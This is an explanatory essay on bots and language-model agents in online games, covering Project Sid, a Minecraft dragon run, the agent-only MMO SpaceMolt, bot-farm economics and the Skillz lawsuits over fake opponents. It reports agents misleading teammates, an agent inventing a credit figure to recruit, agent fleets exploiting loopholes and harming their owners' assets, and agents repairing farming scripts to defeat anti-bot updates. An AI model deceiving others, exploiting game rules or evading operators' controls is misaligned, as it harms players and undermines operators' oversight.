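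But a private bot spares only its owner, while removing the daily tasks would give all players their time back.

According to Piwoński, the creator of the private server ran 1,800 bots at once to provide company, without noticeably slowing the computer. Players who join a server because it advertises chatting bots get what they were promised, but those who expected to meet people may feel cheated when they learn that most of the players they met were programs, even if every bot was friendly.

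## How language-model agents behave on game servers

A farming bot repeats a profitable task, while a human player also explores, chats, makes friends and gets bored. Language-model agents can do some of both, and since 2024 researchers and hobbyists have watched them in Minecraft and in an online game built only for agents. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its owner's instructions, so it helps to read each result alongside the agent's prompt.

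### Project Sid

In 2024, the company Altera placed groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft. According to its report, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the largest earlier experiments of this kind had 25 to 50 agents.

Agents of that period easily formed false beliefs about their own situation. An agent with no bagel might say it was eating one, then later read its own words and conclude that it didn't need food. Agents also misled one another. If separate calls to the language model handled talking and acting, an agent could promise a neighbour a pickaxe and then go exploring instead. The neighbour might then try to mine with a pickaxe it had never received.

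Altera designed an architecture called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration) to prevent this. Each agent had ten modules running at the same time, which worked together roughly as follows:

1. The modules read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. One stores memories, for example, and another tracks how other agents seem to feel.
2. A filter passes only part of this record to a central module, the Cognitive Controller.
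3. The controller makes one high-level decision, such as giving the neighbour a pickaxe.
4. It sends that decision to the modules that talk and act, so that the agent's words match its actions.
5. An "action awareness" module compares the outcome with what the agent expected, so the agent can notice a failure.

Because the modules ran at different speeds, an agent could react to danger without waiting for its slower planning to finish.

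To test the agents individually, the researchers placed 25 of them too far apart to meet and told them to explore and gather items. After half an hour, each agent had collected an average of 17 different items. The best had 30 to 40, about as many as a person with some Minecraft experience. Agents without the action awareness module collected fewer. In a longer test, 49 agents together found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items in four hours. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers could not get this performance from older models.

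### Roles, taxes and a religion

Altera's main experiments tested whether groups of agents would develop some features of a society.

| Experiment | Agents | Length | Runs | What the researchers supplied | What they left to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 for each kind of village | A shared goal, the location of farms and mines, an order not to become builders | Which job each agent did |
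| Taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 for each condition | A 20% tax, signals to pay it, a timetable for voting, agents with fixed opinions | Comments, votes and payments |
| Religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | The religion and 20 priests eager to spread it | Where agents went and what they repeated |

In the roles experiment, all 30 agents had the same personality and the same goal, to survive and create an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent read a summary of what the others were doing and chose a smaller goal for itself. GPT-4o later read these goals in sets of five and gave each agent a job title. The jobs included farmer, miner, engineer, guard and blacksmith, and most agents kept the same one. Their actions matched their titles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences.

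When the researchers removed the social awareness module, the agents chose similar jobs and did not stick to them. This is good evidence that knowing what the others were doing led the agents to divide the work. It is less clear how much they would have stuck to their jobs without being told to, because the prompt told them to keep their current goal unless they had achieved it. Altera also found "curators" only in a village where it had told the agents to create art, and "strategists" only in one where it had told them to create a military society.

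The tax experiment had 25 ordinary agents, three "influencers" who argued for either higher or lower taxes, and an election manager. Every two minutes, the agents received a signal to put a share of their possessions in a community chest. They could comment on the constitution, which set the tax at 20 percent. The manager turned their comments into amendments, the agents voted, and the new constitution took effect after ten minutes.

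Before the vote, the agents paid about 20 percent. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution cut the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and the average payment fell to 9 percent. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. When the researchers kept the old constitution whatever the agents wanted, payments stayed the same, so the influencers' arguments were not enough without a change in the written rule. Agents without several of PIANO's modules paid more in the second half whichever side the influencers took.

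The agents' choice of a new tax rate was less independent than it looks. In the sample prompt for an anti-tax influencer, the researchers had already written that the tax "should be around 5-10%", and the agents persuaded one another to adopt that figure.

The agents paid their taxes even though the experiment had no police. This is only weak evidence that they are more law-abiding than gold farmers, because they had little reason to cheat. The game world ended after 20 minutes, and no owner was going to sell what they kept.

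The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody faith devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Its 20 priests all started in the same town, one of six, with prompts that described them as unable to help inviting others to join. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it used the word "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it mentioned only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached new areas as priests and converts travelled.

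This measure shows that the words spread, but not that any agent believed them. An agent that told a priest it rejected the Spaghetti Monster would count as a convert. The researchers never moved an agent back to a lower level, so the count of believers could not fall. They did only one run and had no comparison world without priests to show how often agents would mention spaghetti anyway. They had tried larger worlds, with more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the server and some agents stopped responding.

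Altera accepted that its agents could not show how people first came up with democracy or money, because the underlying model had already learned about both from human writing. The Transmitter's *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, a commentary for neuroscientists, makes the related point that experimenters can give the agents goals and ideas, then use the model's ability to role-play to encourage interesting social behaviour.

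### Four agents and a dragon

Two years later, the DeepMind team behind the Minecraft dragon run gave its four agents much less direction. Their only instructions about the game were one paragraph telling them to defeat the dragon and decide among themselves how to share the work. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, with no special module for social life.

Faldor and colleagues report that each agent played by writing short programs, such as one to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, a free software library for controlling Minecraft characters, ran each program and returned a written report, which the agent read before writing the next program. A typical program ran for about half a minute. The agents spent roughly 60 percent of their time reading, thinking and writing while their characters had no program running.

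Ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed a division of labour in the game's chat. Another replied with a different plan, and the four soon settled into roles. Later, an agent drowned while carrying all twelve items the team needed to reach the dragon. Minecraft characters come back after dying but drop what they were carrying. The drowned agent and a teammate each told a third agent exactly where the items were and when they would vanish, and that agent recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. They made progress once one of them realised that ten crystals kept healing the dragon, and worked out how to reach the crystals by climbing on stacks of dirt.

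The agents behaved much more like a group of friends playing together than a bot farm. They pursued a distant goal for more than a day and changed their plans when something failed. Some of their good habits came from their general instructions to build reusable tools, keep shared notes and report honestly. But they also took on roles and rescued each other's belongings without being told to.

The agents also had advantages over people. Through Mineflayer, they could detect blocks behind solid rock and read the dragon's internal state, which human players can't do. They had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, and they played on Easy difficulty. Even so, each agent died about once every 11 minutes, and 22 percent of the programs ended in an error. The researchers reported only one run, so the chance that another team would succeed is unknown.

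### The price of thinking

The cost of an agent's time is:

*cost per agent-hour = total model fees ÷ (number of agents × hours played)*

Four agents played for 27 hours and 14 minutes, or about 109 agent-hours in total. Faldor and colleagues estimated the fees at $520, or $4.77 per agent-hour, using an introductory price. At the standard price, the fees would be $1,040, or $9.55 per agent-hour. The agents called the model about 24,000 times, an average of one call every 16 seconds for each agent.

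The hypothetical farm bot in the opening section made a profit of only 25 cents an hour. But suppose an agent spends 20 hours, at a cost of about $95, writing and testing a farming script that ordinary bots then run without a language model.

| How the farm uses the model | Model cost per bot-hour | Result per bot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| An agent thinks through every move | $4.77 | $4.52 loss |
| An agent writes a script, which bots run for 100 hours in total | $0.95 | $0.70 loss |
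| An agent writes a script, which bots run for 10,000 hours in total | $0.01 | $0.24 profit |

A hundred bots would earn back the $95 in under four hours. The Minecraft agents already reused code this way. Early in the run, one agent warned the other three about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting function, and all four later used the fix, in a total of 655 programs.

Cheap scripts would also weaken the updates that operators such as Jagex release to disable bots. After each update, a farmer could have an agent repair the broken script instead of hiring a programmer. If each repair cost as much as the original script, the operator would have to break the script several times a day to make a farm of 100 bots unprofitable.

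The farm would still have the usual weaknesses of scripted bots. Its hundred bots would follow the same routine, a pattern that NCSoft's systems are built to detect. A game's operator can also make the world less predictable, as EVE Frontier's developer intends, so that the bots have to consult the model more often. In this example, 25 cents would pay for about three minutes of an agent's thinking per hour.

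### An MMO without human players

SpaceMolt is a free, text-based space MMO that opened on 31 January 2026. Only agents play it, and they can mine, trade, explore, fight and form factions. Their owners can use any language model.

According to SpaceMolt's website, the game moves forward every ten seconds and allows each agent one action at a time. A fast script therefore gets no more turns than a slow model, at most 8,640 a day. People can watch their agents and coach them. Police patrol the central systems of five empires, but the space between them is lawless. Credits, the game's currency, have no value outside it, so owners have less reason to farm currency than in an ordinary MMO.

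The agents' behaviour seems to depend on how much their owners spend. SpaceMolt's developers observed in *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) that agents using the most advanced models formed factions, negotiated deals and filled the chat. Agents using small models on their owners' own computers had no tokens to spare for conversation, so they behaved like farming bots, repeatedly mining ore and selling it. This is the developers' impression, and they gave no figures for each kind of model.

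Some owners prefer agents that rely less on the language model. SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight: Scripts Are Cheaper Than Tokens* (2026) profiles Brocktree, who runs about 200 agents that mine and haul goods, then pass everything to one bot that hasn't moved since the game's first week. In Aion, dozens of farmers similarly passed their gold to a banker who hardly played. One of SpaceMolt's developers went further and had a single session of Claude Opus 5.5 build and run a fleet of 154 ships. It wrote the code, flew every ship and reached eighth place in the wealth ranking, according to SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void*.

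### Rescuers and believers

The agents' most striking habit was helping strangers. Ships often ran out of fuel in remote places, so the developers let stranded agents offer a reward for rescue. Other agents flew to them, threw some fuel overboard and left without collecting the reward. The developers then removed the rewards and sent every distress call to nearby agents. One faction, End of Line, had counted more than 1,500 rescue requests by 20 March, according to SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026).

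A bot farm gains nothing from unpaid rescues. The developers attributed the rescues to the models' training as helpful assistants, although they had also shown the agents the missions. They then made computer-controlled pirates send false distress calls in the names of real players, and the calls kept fooling the agents.

Agents could keep up a personality without remembering anything. One called GentleCorsair introduced himself to everyone in almost the same words each time his owner started a new session, which a person who had joined weeks before would not need to do. The others always welcomed him. His personality stayed consistent because the same model behaved in much the same way each time.

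Other agents behaved like ambitious players. One faction hoarded more than 17,000 units of copper to corner the market, but the plan failed when its leader went offline for 25 days. A leader of another faction recruited members by promising them 314,000 credits an hour, a figure it seems to have made up.

Agents in SpaceMolt also formed a religion around a quest the developers had written about a mysterious signal from deep space. They decided that the signal was sorting and judging minds, and a group called the Cult of the Signal treated changes to the game's rules as revelations. When a space station near the signal began to fail, members of four factions brought it supplies and restored most of its services in about six hours.

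Gizmodo's *Players of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion* calls this reinterpretation "allegedly spontaneous" and notes that the developers supplied the quest. The developers used Claude to write it at around the same time as another copy of Claude founded the cult. The two copies had similar ideas, which made the quest look like the fulfilment of a prophecy. Agents that share a model can seem to share a culture even if they have never interacted.

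### What the developers had to police

SpaceMolt's developers faced many of the problems that operators of ordinary MMOs have had for years. On the fourth day, they reviewed the game's security and fixed 28 critical faults. SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) compares the agents to thousands of tireless testers because they soon ran into every mistake in the code.

The biggest abuse came from a fleet called Kurarin, which had more than 100 mining and trading bots. Dozens of them began destroying themselves in waves so that their owner could collect the free equipment that came with each new ship. When the developers closed this loophole, the bots killed the owner's other characters to gain combat experience. It is unclear whether the owner or an agent thought of these tricks, but both tricks are typical of people who farm with bots.

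Kurarin also accounted for much of the game's activity. SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026) reports that recorded events fell by 56 percent overnight after Kurarin's owner quit. Activity in a game that admits agents may therefore depend on a few people who can leave at any time.

Developers often found it easier to identify a fleet of agents than to work out its purpose. Fifteen agents named after gods moved and traded together, and the developers knew they all belonged to one owner, but not what they were for. Another set of accounts repeatedly destroyed themselves, causing 634 deaths in one day. Their owner may have been exploiting the game, testing something or running a broken script.

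A single account can be enough for griefing. An agent called AetherWraith, which had never sent a message, wrecked a space station, and the effects spread to ore markets and shipbuilding. The victim was sometimes the agent's own owner. One agent blew up its owner's new cargo ship, and the owner then hid the self-destruct command from his agents.

The developers also had to protect one of their own agents from players. The agent reads bug reports and writes fixes for the game, so a player might try to trick it into making a change in their favor. A human still has to approve its work. An ordinary MMO that used an agent to handle reports or appeals would need a similar check.

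### The numbers behind the stories

SpaceMolt's posts give the following figures for its first months:

| | 19 February | 20 March | 13 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 2,304 | over 3,400 | over 4,735 |
| Credits in circulation | 180 million | over 700 million | over 1.1 billion |
| Credits per registered agent | about 78,000 | about 206,000 | about 232,000 |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | about 90% | 83% | 89% |

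The number of registered agents doubled in under two months while the amount of money grew sixfold, so the game was creating money much faster than it was removing it. The agents were also producing more goods, which countered the upward pressure that extra money tends to put on prices. By April they had made so many weapons that the price of weapons fell.

The wealth figures count accounts, not owners, so the extreme inequality they show may not exist among people. Brocktree's fleet would appear as one rich agent and about 200 poor ones, even though everything belongs to the same person. If one person owned several rich agents, the figures would instead understate inequality among people. To measure that inequality, the developers would have to group the accounts by owner.

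The developers also claimed that they had not set any of the prices. But computer-controlled traders bought common ores at fixed prices, and the developers used their own agent, DriftMiner-7, to buy ore when nobody else would. They said that trade among the agents had made DriftMiner-7's offers unnecessary by 19 February.

The figures may be unreliable. The 18 February post gives 30,940 completed trades since the start, and the next day's post gives 169,634. Trade is unlikely to have grown that fast in a day, so the two totals probably use different counting methods. Claude wrote the March and April posts, and the developers warned that they could not verify every detail. SpaceMolt's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, lists a public dataset on the game's economy, which may let outsiders check some of these claims.

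### A race in EVE Frontier

SpaceMolt's agents have ten seconds to choose each action. Pilots in faster games have much less time. EVE Frontier's designers rely on demanding flight and combat to stop one person from running several ships. An agent that could fly well, as AI pilots tried to do in the game's 320 km race, would remove much of that difficulty.

A race is only a partial test, though, because a pilot in the live game also has to save fuel, search for resources and survive an ambush. A farmer would care whether the agent could do all this for less than its cargo was worth. At $4.77 an hour, the agent would need valuable cargo to make a profit.

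### Doubts about agent societies

Researchers who study social simulation have criticized the experiments with groups of agents. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that an agent can sound like a voter or a shopkeeper without making decisions the way a real one would. Small changes in the wording of a prompt, the agent's memory or the order of events can alter the outcome. Researchers also tend to present a few striking conversations as evidence without showing how much the results vary between runs.

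*Project Sid* avoids part of this criticism because its experiments on roles and taxes included repeated runs and controls, though its religion experiment had neither. SpaceMolt's stories are the kind of evidence that worries Li and Tao most, because the developers picked the most entertaining events from 272,000 chat messages.

Li and Tao also warn against crediting agents with effects that come from their surroundings. In SpaceMolt, for example, agents were willing to rescue others from the start, but the rescue system worked better once the developers sent distress calls to nearby ships. Someone who read only the agents' conversations might attribute all of the improvement to their kindness.

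One reply is that agents do not have to resemble people to be worth studying. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers treat groups of agents as a subject of their own. This is the more useful approach for a game operator, because agents that flood a market with ore affect miners the same way whether or not they think like humans.

Lee and colleagues call such a group a society only if its members have their own objectives, live under shared rules, make their own decisions and interact over time in large numbers. They believe no existing system fully meets all four conditions. They compare agents with little autonomy to the trading programs on financial exchanges, which carry out their firms' strategies and so form a society of firms. By that reasoning, Brocktree's 200 agents are one member of SpaceMolt's society. It is also unclear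 whether the agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, count as separate members, because outsiders cannot tell from the posts how much users steered the agents.

Anyone trying to govern a platform also needs research on how humans steer agents, because agents that enter a commercial game will have owners who tell them what to do. Existing experiments tested few kinds of instruction. Altera asked most of its villagers to build a community, and DeepMind asked its team to kill a dragon and not to exploit flaws in the environment. A gold farmer would ask agents to make as much money as possible and might let them exploit profitable flaws. It would be useful to compare the same agents under both sets of instructions.

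Short runs are another weakness. Twenty minutes is too little time for an agent to gain from cheating its neighbours or to suffer for it later. SpaceMolt has run for months, so it is better evidence on this point, but it has no controls and its developers kept changing the rules. They released 49 new versions in its second month.

### Playing alongside people

There is very little evidence from servers where people and language-model agents play together. Every inhabitant in *Project Sid*'s society experiments was an agent, and DeepMind allowed no human input during its run. SpaceMolt and The Null Epoch are MMOs for agents only, and Firespawn built The Null Epoch to test them.

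The exceptions are small. The owner of the private World of Warcraft server with 1,800 bots used a language model for the bots' conversation and ordinary bot software to play the game. The school pupils tried to spot AI players in short deduction games with no economy. DeepMind and Fenris plan a study of agents and people in EVE Frontier that would be much closer to an ordinary MMO, but it has not started.

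None of this shows whether people earn less, pay higher prices or leave when capable agents join their world. An operator could find out by opening several identical servers, assigning players to them at random and adding agents to half. After a few months, it could compare prices, people's hourly earnings and how many people still played. It would need to test agents given a farmer's instructions as well as friendly agents.

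People might also change how the agents behave. SpaceMolt's rescuers were safe enough among the other agents, which were also helpful except for the pirates that the developers had taught to lie. On a mixed server, a human thief who discovered that the rescuers answered every distress call could rob them repeatedly.

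## Whether operators have reason to govern bots well

Bans, official currency and rules for admitted agents all depend on the operator to implement them. Operators usually have a reason to do this well, because bots annoy paying customers. But operators also make money from some bot accounts, and a few have run their own bots against paying players.

### What a bot is worth to its operator

In a game with subscriptions, each bot account can bring in money. After the RuneScape bot nuke, Jagex needed a new or returning member for each of the roughly 150,000 paying accounts it had closed to keep its income from falling. The loss may have been smaller than it looked, though, because farmers often paid with stolen cards.

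Bots also make a game look busier, and EVE's player numbers fell when CCP purged them. So a company that wants to impress investors or advertisers has a motive to leave bots alone. That doesn't prove companies act on this motive, and both CCP and Jagex closed thousands of paying accounts and publicised the closures.

An operator that sells currency has more reason to fight bot farms that supply illicit sellers, but less reason to fight bots that farm only to pay for their own subscriptions. At the original American prices, a WoW Token cost $20 and paid for a month of play that otherwise cost about $15, so Blizzard earned about $5 more when an account paid in gold, whether a person or a bot had farmed it. Blizzard earns nothing when a player buys gold from an illicit seller. World of Warcraft players who accused Blizzard of taking over the sellers' business were right that it made money this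 way, but that does not show that Blizzard tolerated bots for that money.

Enforcement also costs money. In the Glider case, the appeals court noted that Blizzard spent $940,000 a year answering complaints about bots. *As World of Warcraft players take on the Casino Bots themselves* (McGlynn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company had "a few folks looking into ideas" for dealing with World of Warcraft's casino bots. That suggests a small effort at the time, although a casual remark is weak evidence of a company's budget.

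Bans can lead to legal costs too. The law firm Fenwick warns in *Game Studios May Be Underestimating Mass Arbitration Risk* that lawyers may recruit thousands of unhappy players and file their claims against a studio all at once. Many studios require players to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and the fees for thousands of cases can be high before any are heard. Fenwick sells advice on this risk, but an operator worried about it might leave more doubtful accounts unbanned, including some bots.

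The best evidence that bots drive people away comes from Team Fortress 2, where the number of players roughly doubled after each purge. Valve still took years to act, even though it collected no subscription fees from the bots. A company may therefore be slow to remove bots because it has more lucrative work for its staff, rather than because it profits from them.

### When the operator owns the bots

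Some phone apps let people play solitaire or bingo for money. Each player pays an entry fee, and the best score wins a prize. The companies call these games of skill, which helps them avoid gambling rules. They need enough players of similar ability to start a tournament at any hour, which the industry calls liquidity. CTech's *Is your solitaire opponent actually a bot?* reports that Skillz, an American company that opened the first such platform in 2012, argued that newer rivals are tempted to invent opponents when they lack players.

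Bots also give the operator an interest in who wins. Suppose ten players each pay $1 to enter a tournament with an $8 prize.

| Entrants | Fees from people | Average prize paid to people | Operator keeps, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | $10 | $8 | $0.20 |
| One person and nine bots; the person wins 1 time in 10 | $1 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| One person and nine bots; the person wins 1 time in 20 | $1 | $0.40 | $0.60 |

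When all ten players in a tournament are people, the operator makes the same amount whoever wins. Replacing nine of them with bots lets it triple its margin by making the bots harder to beat, and start the tournament as soon as one customer joins.

### Skillz v. AviaGames

Skillz sued a competitor, AviaGames, in 2021 for copying its patented technology. Bots became an issue in the case only in 2023. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Skillz Platform Inc. v. AviaGames Inc* (2023), the judge reopened the exchange of evidence that August so that Skillz could investigate them. A magistrate judge then ordered AviaGames to hand over 88 documents that it wanted to keep confidential as communications with its lawyers. The order relied on an exception for clients who use legal advice to further a crime or fraud. AviaGames objected, and the district judge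 upheld the order only in part.

AviaGames' chief executive, Vickie Chen, denied using bots, but JIPEL's *Angry Gamers Developer Caught Using Bots in Disguise of Humans* (2024) recounts that the court thought messages between executives suggested otherwise. GamesBeat's *Feds seek info on allegations AviaGames uses bots to scam humans* reports that Skillz told the court a federal grand jury wanted information about AviaGames and its top executives, though such a request is not a charge.

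On 9 February 2024 a jury awarded Skillz $42.9 million for AviaGames's wilful patent infringement. Skillz's lawyers say in King & Spalding's *Cases & Deals* that the newly disclosed evidence helped them show how AviaGames infringed the patent when it used bots in cash games. The jury did not decide whether AviaGames had cheated its customers. The companies later settled for $80 million, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud*.

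The customers brought their own class action in 2023. According to the same court's order in *Pandolfi v. AviaGames, Inc* (2024), they allege that they thought they were facing live opponents, but AviaGames matched them against recordings of earlier games and could choose a recording with a higher score. If the recording won, they say, AviaGames paid nobody and kept the fee. They also accuse the company of using "shark robots" against people who had won a lot of money. No court has yet decided whether these claims are true.

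AviaGames tried to move the dispute to private arbitration. Its terms let only 20 similar claims go forward at a time, so one law firm's more than 4,100 clients would have needed at least 205 rounds. The court refused to enforce the clause, and a federal appeals court agreed on 27 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AviaGames Fails to Get Arbitration in Bots-as-Players Lawsuit* (2025). Androvett's *SCOTUS Denies AviaGames Certiorari on Arbitration Issues*, a press release for the players' lawyers, says the Supreme Court then declined to hear the company's appeal and the case returned to California, where the lawyers want a jury trial.

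### Skillz v. Papaya Gaming

Skillz sued Papaya Gaming, the Israeli maker of Solitaire Cash, for false advertising in 2024, and this case did decide whether a company had misled people about bots. According to the judge's account of the evidence, summarised in *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (Tushnet, 2026), Papaya's algorithms set a score without playing the game and attached a username and profile to it, so that the customer seemed to have lost to, or beaten, another person.

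Some bots only filled empty places, but others were "tailored" to produce a particular result, such as a win for someone on a losing streak who might otherwise stop playing. Tailored bots appeared in more than 630 million, or about a quarter, of the 2.6 billion tournaments Papaya held from 2021 to 2024. More than half of all human players entered at least one tournament in which such bots were meant to make them lose. In total, Papaya's platform had over 13 million bot participants and about 11 million people.

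Papaya advertised $6.7 billion in prizes but paid customers only about $2 billion. It told players that its games were fair and that it had "no vested interest" in the result. When customers complained, staff followed executives' instructions to deny using bots. In replies to online comments, Papaya neither confirmed nor denied using them, according to Kelley Drye's *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict*.

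The judge was ruling on Papaya's attempt to overturn the verdict, so she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Skillz. But Papaya had admitted using bots and disputed only their purpose, and documents showed its executives acknowledging that players lost to the bots (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Jury Awards Mobile Game Company $420 Million in Lost Profits*, 2026).

In April 2026 the jury awarded Skillz $420 million in damages. It also advised the judge that Papaya had made $719 million in unjust profits and saved another $652 million by attracting players with fake opponents. On 27 July the judge ordered Papaya to pay the $719 million instead of the $420 million, plus about $10.1 million in legal fees.

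Papaya argued that the damages should reflect what it would have earned if it had run the same bots but advertised honestly. The judge replied that such a business could not have existed, because payment companies would have refused to deal with it and customers would not have wanted to play. This is a strong reason to doubt that a platform in Papaya's position would disclose its bots voluntarily.

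When Papaya removed its bots in late 2023, the number of tournaments fell by only 20 percent, according to its own expert's testimony. By then enough people had joined to fill most tournaments. Skillz's annual revenue had fallen from $384 million to $152 million in two years, while Papaya's had risen from $163 million to $461 million. A new platform could therefore cheat for a few years, then stop and keep the customers it had gained.

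The judgment does not fully remove that temptation. Skillz asked the judge to double the $719 million, and she refused, partly because Papaya was unlikely to repeat the offence. A company that has to return its profits only when caught can still expect to gain if there is a fair chance it won't be caught. The money also goes to Skillz, not to the people who paid to play against bots. In *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects the verdict to encourage class actions by players. Skillz has also sued another games company, Voodoo, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*.

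Two days after the judgment, the judge declined to ban Papaya from using bots, because the offence was the false advertising, not the use of bots. She also rejected a notice that would have told every player about the deception for six months, because the deception had ended more than two years earlier and Skillz had not shown how many current players it had affected.

Skillz has had trouble collecting the money. On 3 August Papaya announced that a Tel Aviv court had temporarily halted collection and that the company had applied for similar protection in the United States while it appealed, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *Papaya Files Concedes It Can't Pay $719M Judgment*. In October a Delaware bankruptcy judge barred Papaya from moving money out of its American accounts, except for certain routine payments that it had to fund from abroad first. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from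 moving money out of the US* (2026) reports that Papaya had sent more than $70 million to Israel before the trial without telling the New York court, which was considering whether to freeze the company's assets.

In an interview that month by Weizberg (2026), *מייסד פאפאיה גיימינג נלחם על האימפריה*, Papaya's founder, Oriel Bachar, defended the use of non-human players as a common industry tactic and said the company had not acted in secret. The day after the interview appeared, the Delaware judge found his testimony about the transfers "not credible".

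At a hearing in Tel Aviv on 17 November, the judge stressed the importance of keeping Papaya in business and told Skillz, which opposed Papaya's repayment plan, to offer a concrete alternative (Shafir, 2026, *תרנגולת שמטילה ביצי זהב*). An expert for Papaya had valued its equity at about $1.29 billion, so the company may still be worth more than it owes Skillz.

### Bots that fill ordinary matches

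Many mainstream games also use bots to fill matches, usually without cash prizes. JIPEL points out that beginners can try new characters against bots without other players harassing them. In 2019, Epic Games announced that it was adding bots to ordinary matches of its shooter Fortnite but keeping them out of competitive ones. This was much fairer than what Papaya did, because players knew about the bots and were not paying to compete against them for a prize.

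Even with a general announcement, a player who has just won can't tell how many of the losers were people unless the game labels each bot. The operator may prefer not to label them because an easy win can keep someone playing, which was also the purpose of Papaya's tailored wins. Labels would make some victories feel less impressive, but players could decide for themselves how much those victories mean.

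### Councils, votes and audits

Players of EVE Online elect a Council of Stellar Management, which advises the game's operator but cannot overrule it. In *Friday EVE Online Bullet Points about the Next Expansion*, the blogger wilhelm2451 (2026) advises voters to prefer candidates who want to stop the operator from doing "dumb things" over those who promise to make it act, but thinks either kind "nearly never" succeeds.

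The voting rule is also awkward for a council that might advise on bots, because each subscribed account gets a vote and a person with ten accounts gets ten. A farm could pay for its subscriptions with farmed ISK and vote with every account. One vote per person would be fairer, but CCP would have to work out which accounts belong to the same owner.

EVE Frontier's *Conclave of Luminaries* introduces the game's own player representation group. If the developer puts the game's basic laws on a blockchain as planned, the group will have the most influence before launch, because afterwards even the developer could not change those laws at the players' request.

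RuneScape's players voted to restore free trade, and Jagex complied. The vote was a real check on Jagex, but restoring free trade made bots harder to control. Jagex also chose when to hold the vote, three years after it had limited trade. Players of Team Fortress 2 had no vote and relied on petitions and bad reviews. Valve's purge came within weeks of their second campaign, but Valve did not say whether the campaign had prompted it.

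Published ban figures are a weaker check because the operator decides what to count, and the total covers only accounts it wanted to remove. Papaya could have published monthly counts of the cheaters it banned without mentioning its own 13 million bots.

An outside auditor could have found Papaya's bots without recognising any of them individually, just by comparing the prizes Papaya advertised with the prizes it paid and asking where the other $4.7 billion had gone. For a game without cash prizes, an auditor could check a sample of accounts against payment and login records, or review a sample of bans to see how many were mistakes. The operator would have to give the auditor access to private data, not just a selection prepared by its own staff.

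In the Skillz cases, lawsuits served as audits. The court forced AviaGames to produce documents, and Papaya's records revealed how its tournaments worked. Litigation was an expensive way to get this information. The judge found that Papaya "slow-walked and obstructed" the release of evidence and had wrongly blacked out relevant passages that Skillz learned about only during the trial. A rival losing hundreds of millions of dollars had a reason to persist that a player who had lost $20 lacked.

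### An AI developer as part-owner

Google DeepMind has a financial interest in one of the game worlds where its agents may operate. It took a minority stake in CCP, the developer of EVE, when CCP bought itself from its owner, Pearl Abyss, for $120 million and became Fenris Creations, as Blockchaingamer.biz's *Google DeepMind takes a minority stake in rebranded EVE dev Fenris Creations* reports.

DeepMind's interests can hardly conflict with the players' while the two companies' research stays on an offline copy of EVE Online, but they could once agents enter a live game. Suppose players complain that agents are taking the best asteroids, and Fenris considers limiting the agents to two hours a day. DeepMind would lose research time, and Fenris would have to choose between its customers and a shareholder that is also its research partner. As a minority shareholder, DeepMind could not normally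 force the decision, but Fenris may not want to disappoint it.

DeepMind also has reasons to want the players to be happy. If they left, its shares in Fenris would lose value and its research would suffer, because the research needs a world full of people. The stake therefore creates a possible conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that DeepMind has influenced any rule. To reduce the conflict, Fenris could publish, before agents enter a live game, what would make it remove them, and let someone outside both companies judge whether that had happened.

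## Whether the lessons of games hold on other platforms

Fenris could remove every agent from EVE Frontier because it runs the whole game. AI agents now also shop, post and fill in forms on websites whose owners have much less control. Sceptics have several reasons to think game bots are a poor guide to what will happen there.

### The case against the comparison

A game operator writes every rule of its world, and its server records every trade. Lee and colleagues, who study societies of agents, argue that agents on the open internet have nothing similar and meet through improvised channels, without common rules or a way to settle disputes.

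Players also lose more than shoppers do when a program acts for them. Mark Gerhard of Jagex objected to computers playing against computers because playing is the point of RuneScape, but someone who needs batteries loses nothing if a program orders them. The American AI company Perplexity made a similar point when Amazon took it to court, comparing its shopping agent to the Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

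Many agents also work for customers a shop wants to keep, whereas gold farmers broke the rules to supply buyers who were breaking them too. The appeals court in the Amazon case thought banning Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The bots in most research on games could not hold a conversation. A language-model agent can haggle, complain to customer service and write a convincing review, so lessons from simple game scripts may not apply to it.

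### How far the objections go

The open internet is very unlike a game, but a single platform is closer to one. Amazon sets the terms of its shop, keeps a record of every order and can close accounts. It has much less power than a game operator over what things are worth. Jagex could cap trades and Blizzard could sell gold because they had created their games' currencies, whereas a ticket seller can't create more seats. Remedies that redesign an economy will therefore be hard to copy, while those that rely on accounts and records should work better. Game operators' control was also limited, since they had no authority over the websites where farmers sold gold.

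A game operator can also undo more of the damage than a website can. Blizzard removed illicit gold from players' accounts, but a website cannot restore the time a detective spent on a false lead.

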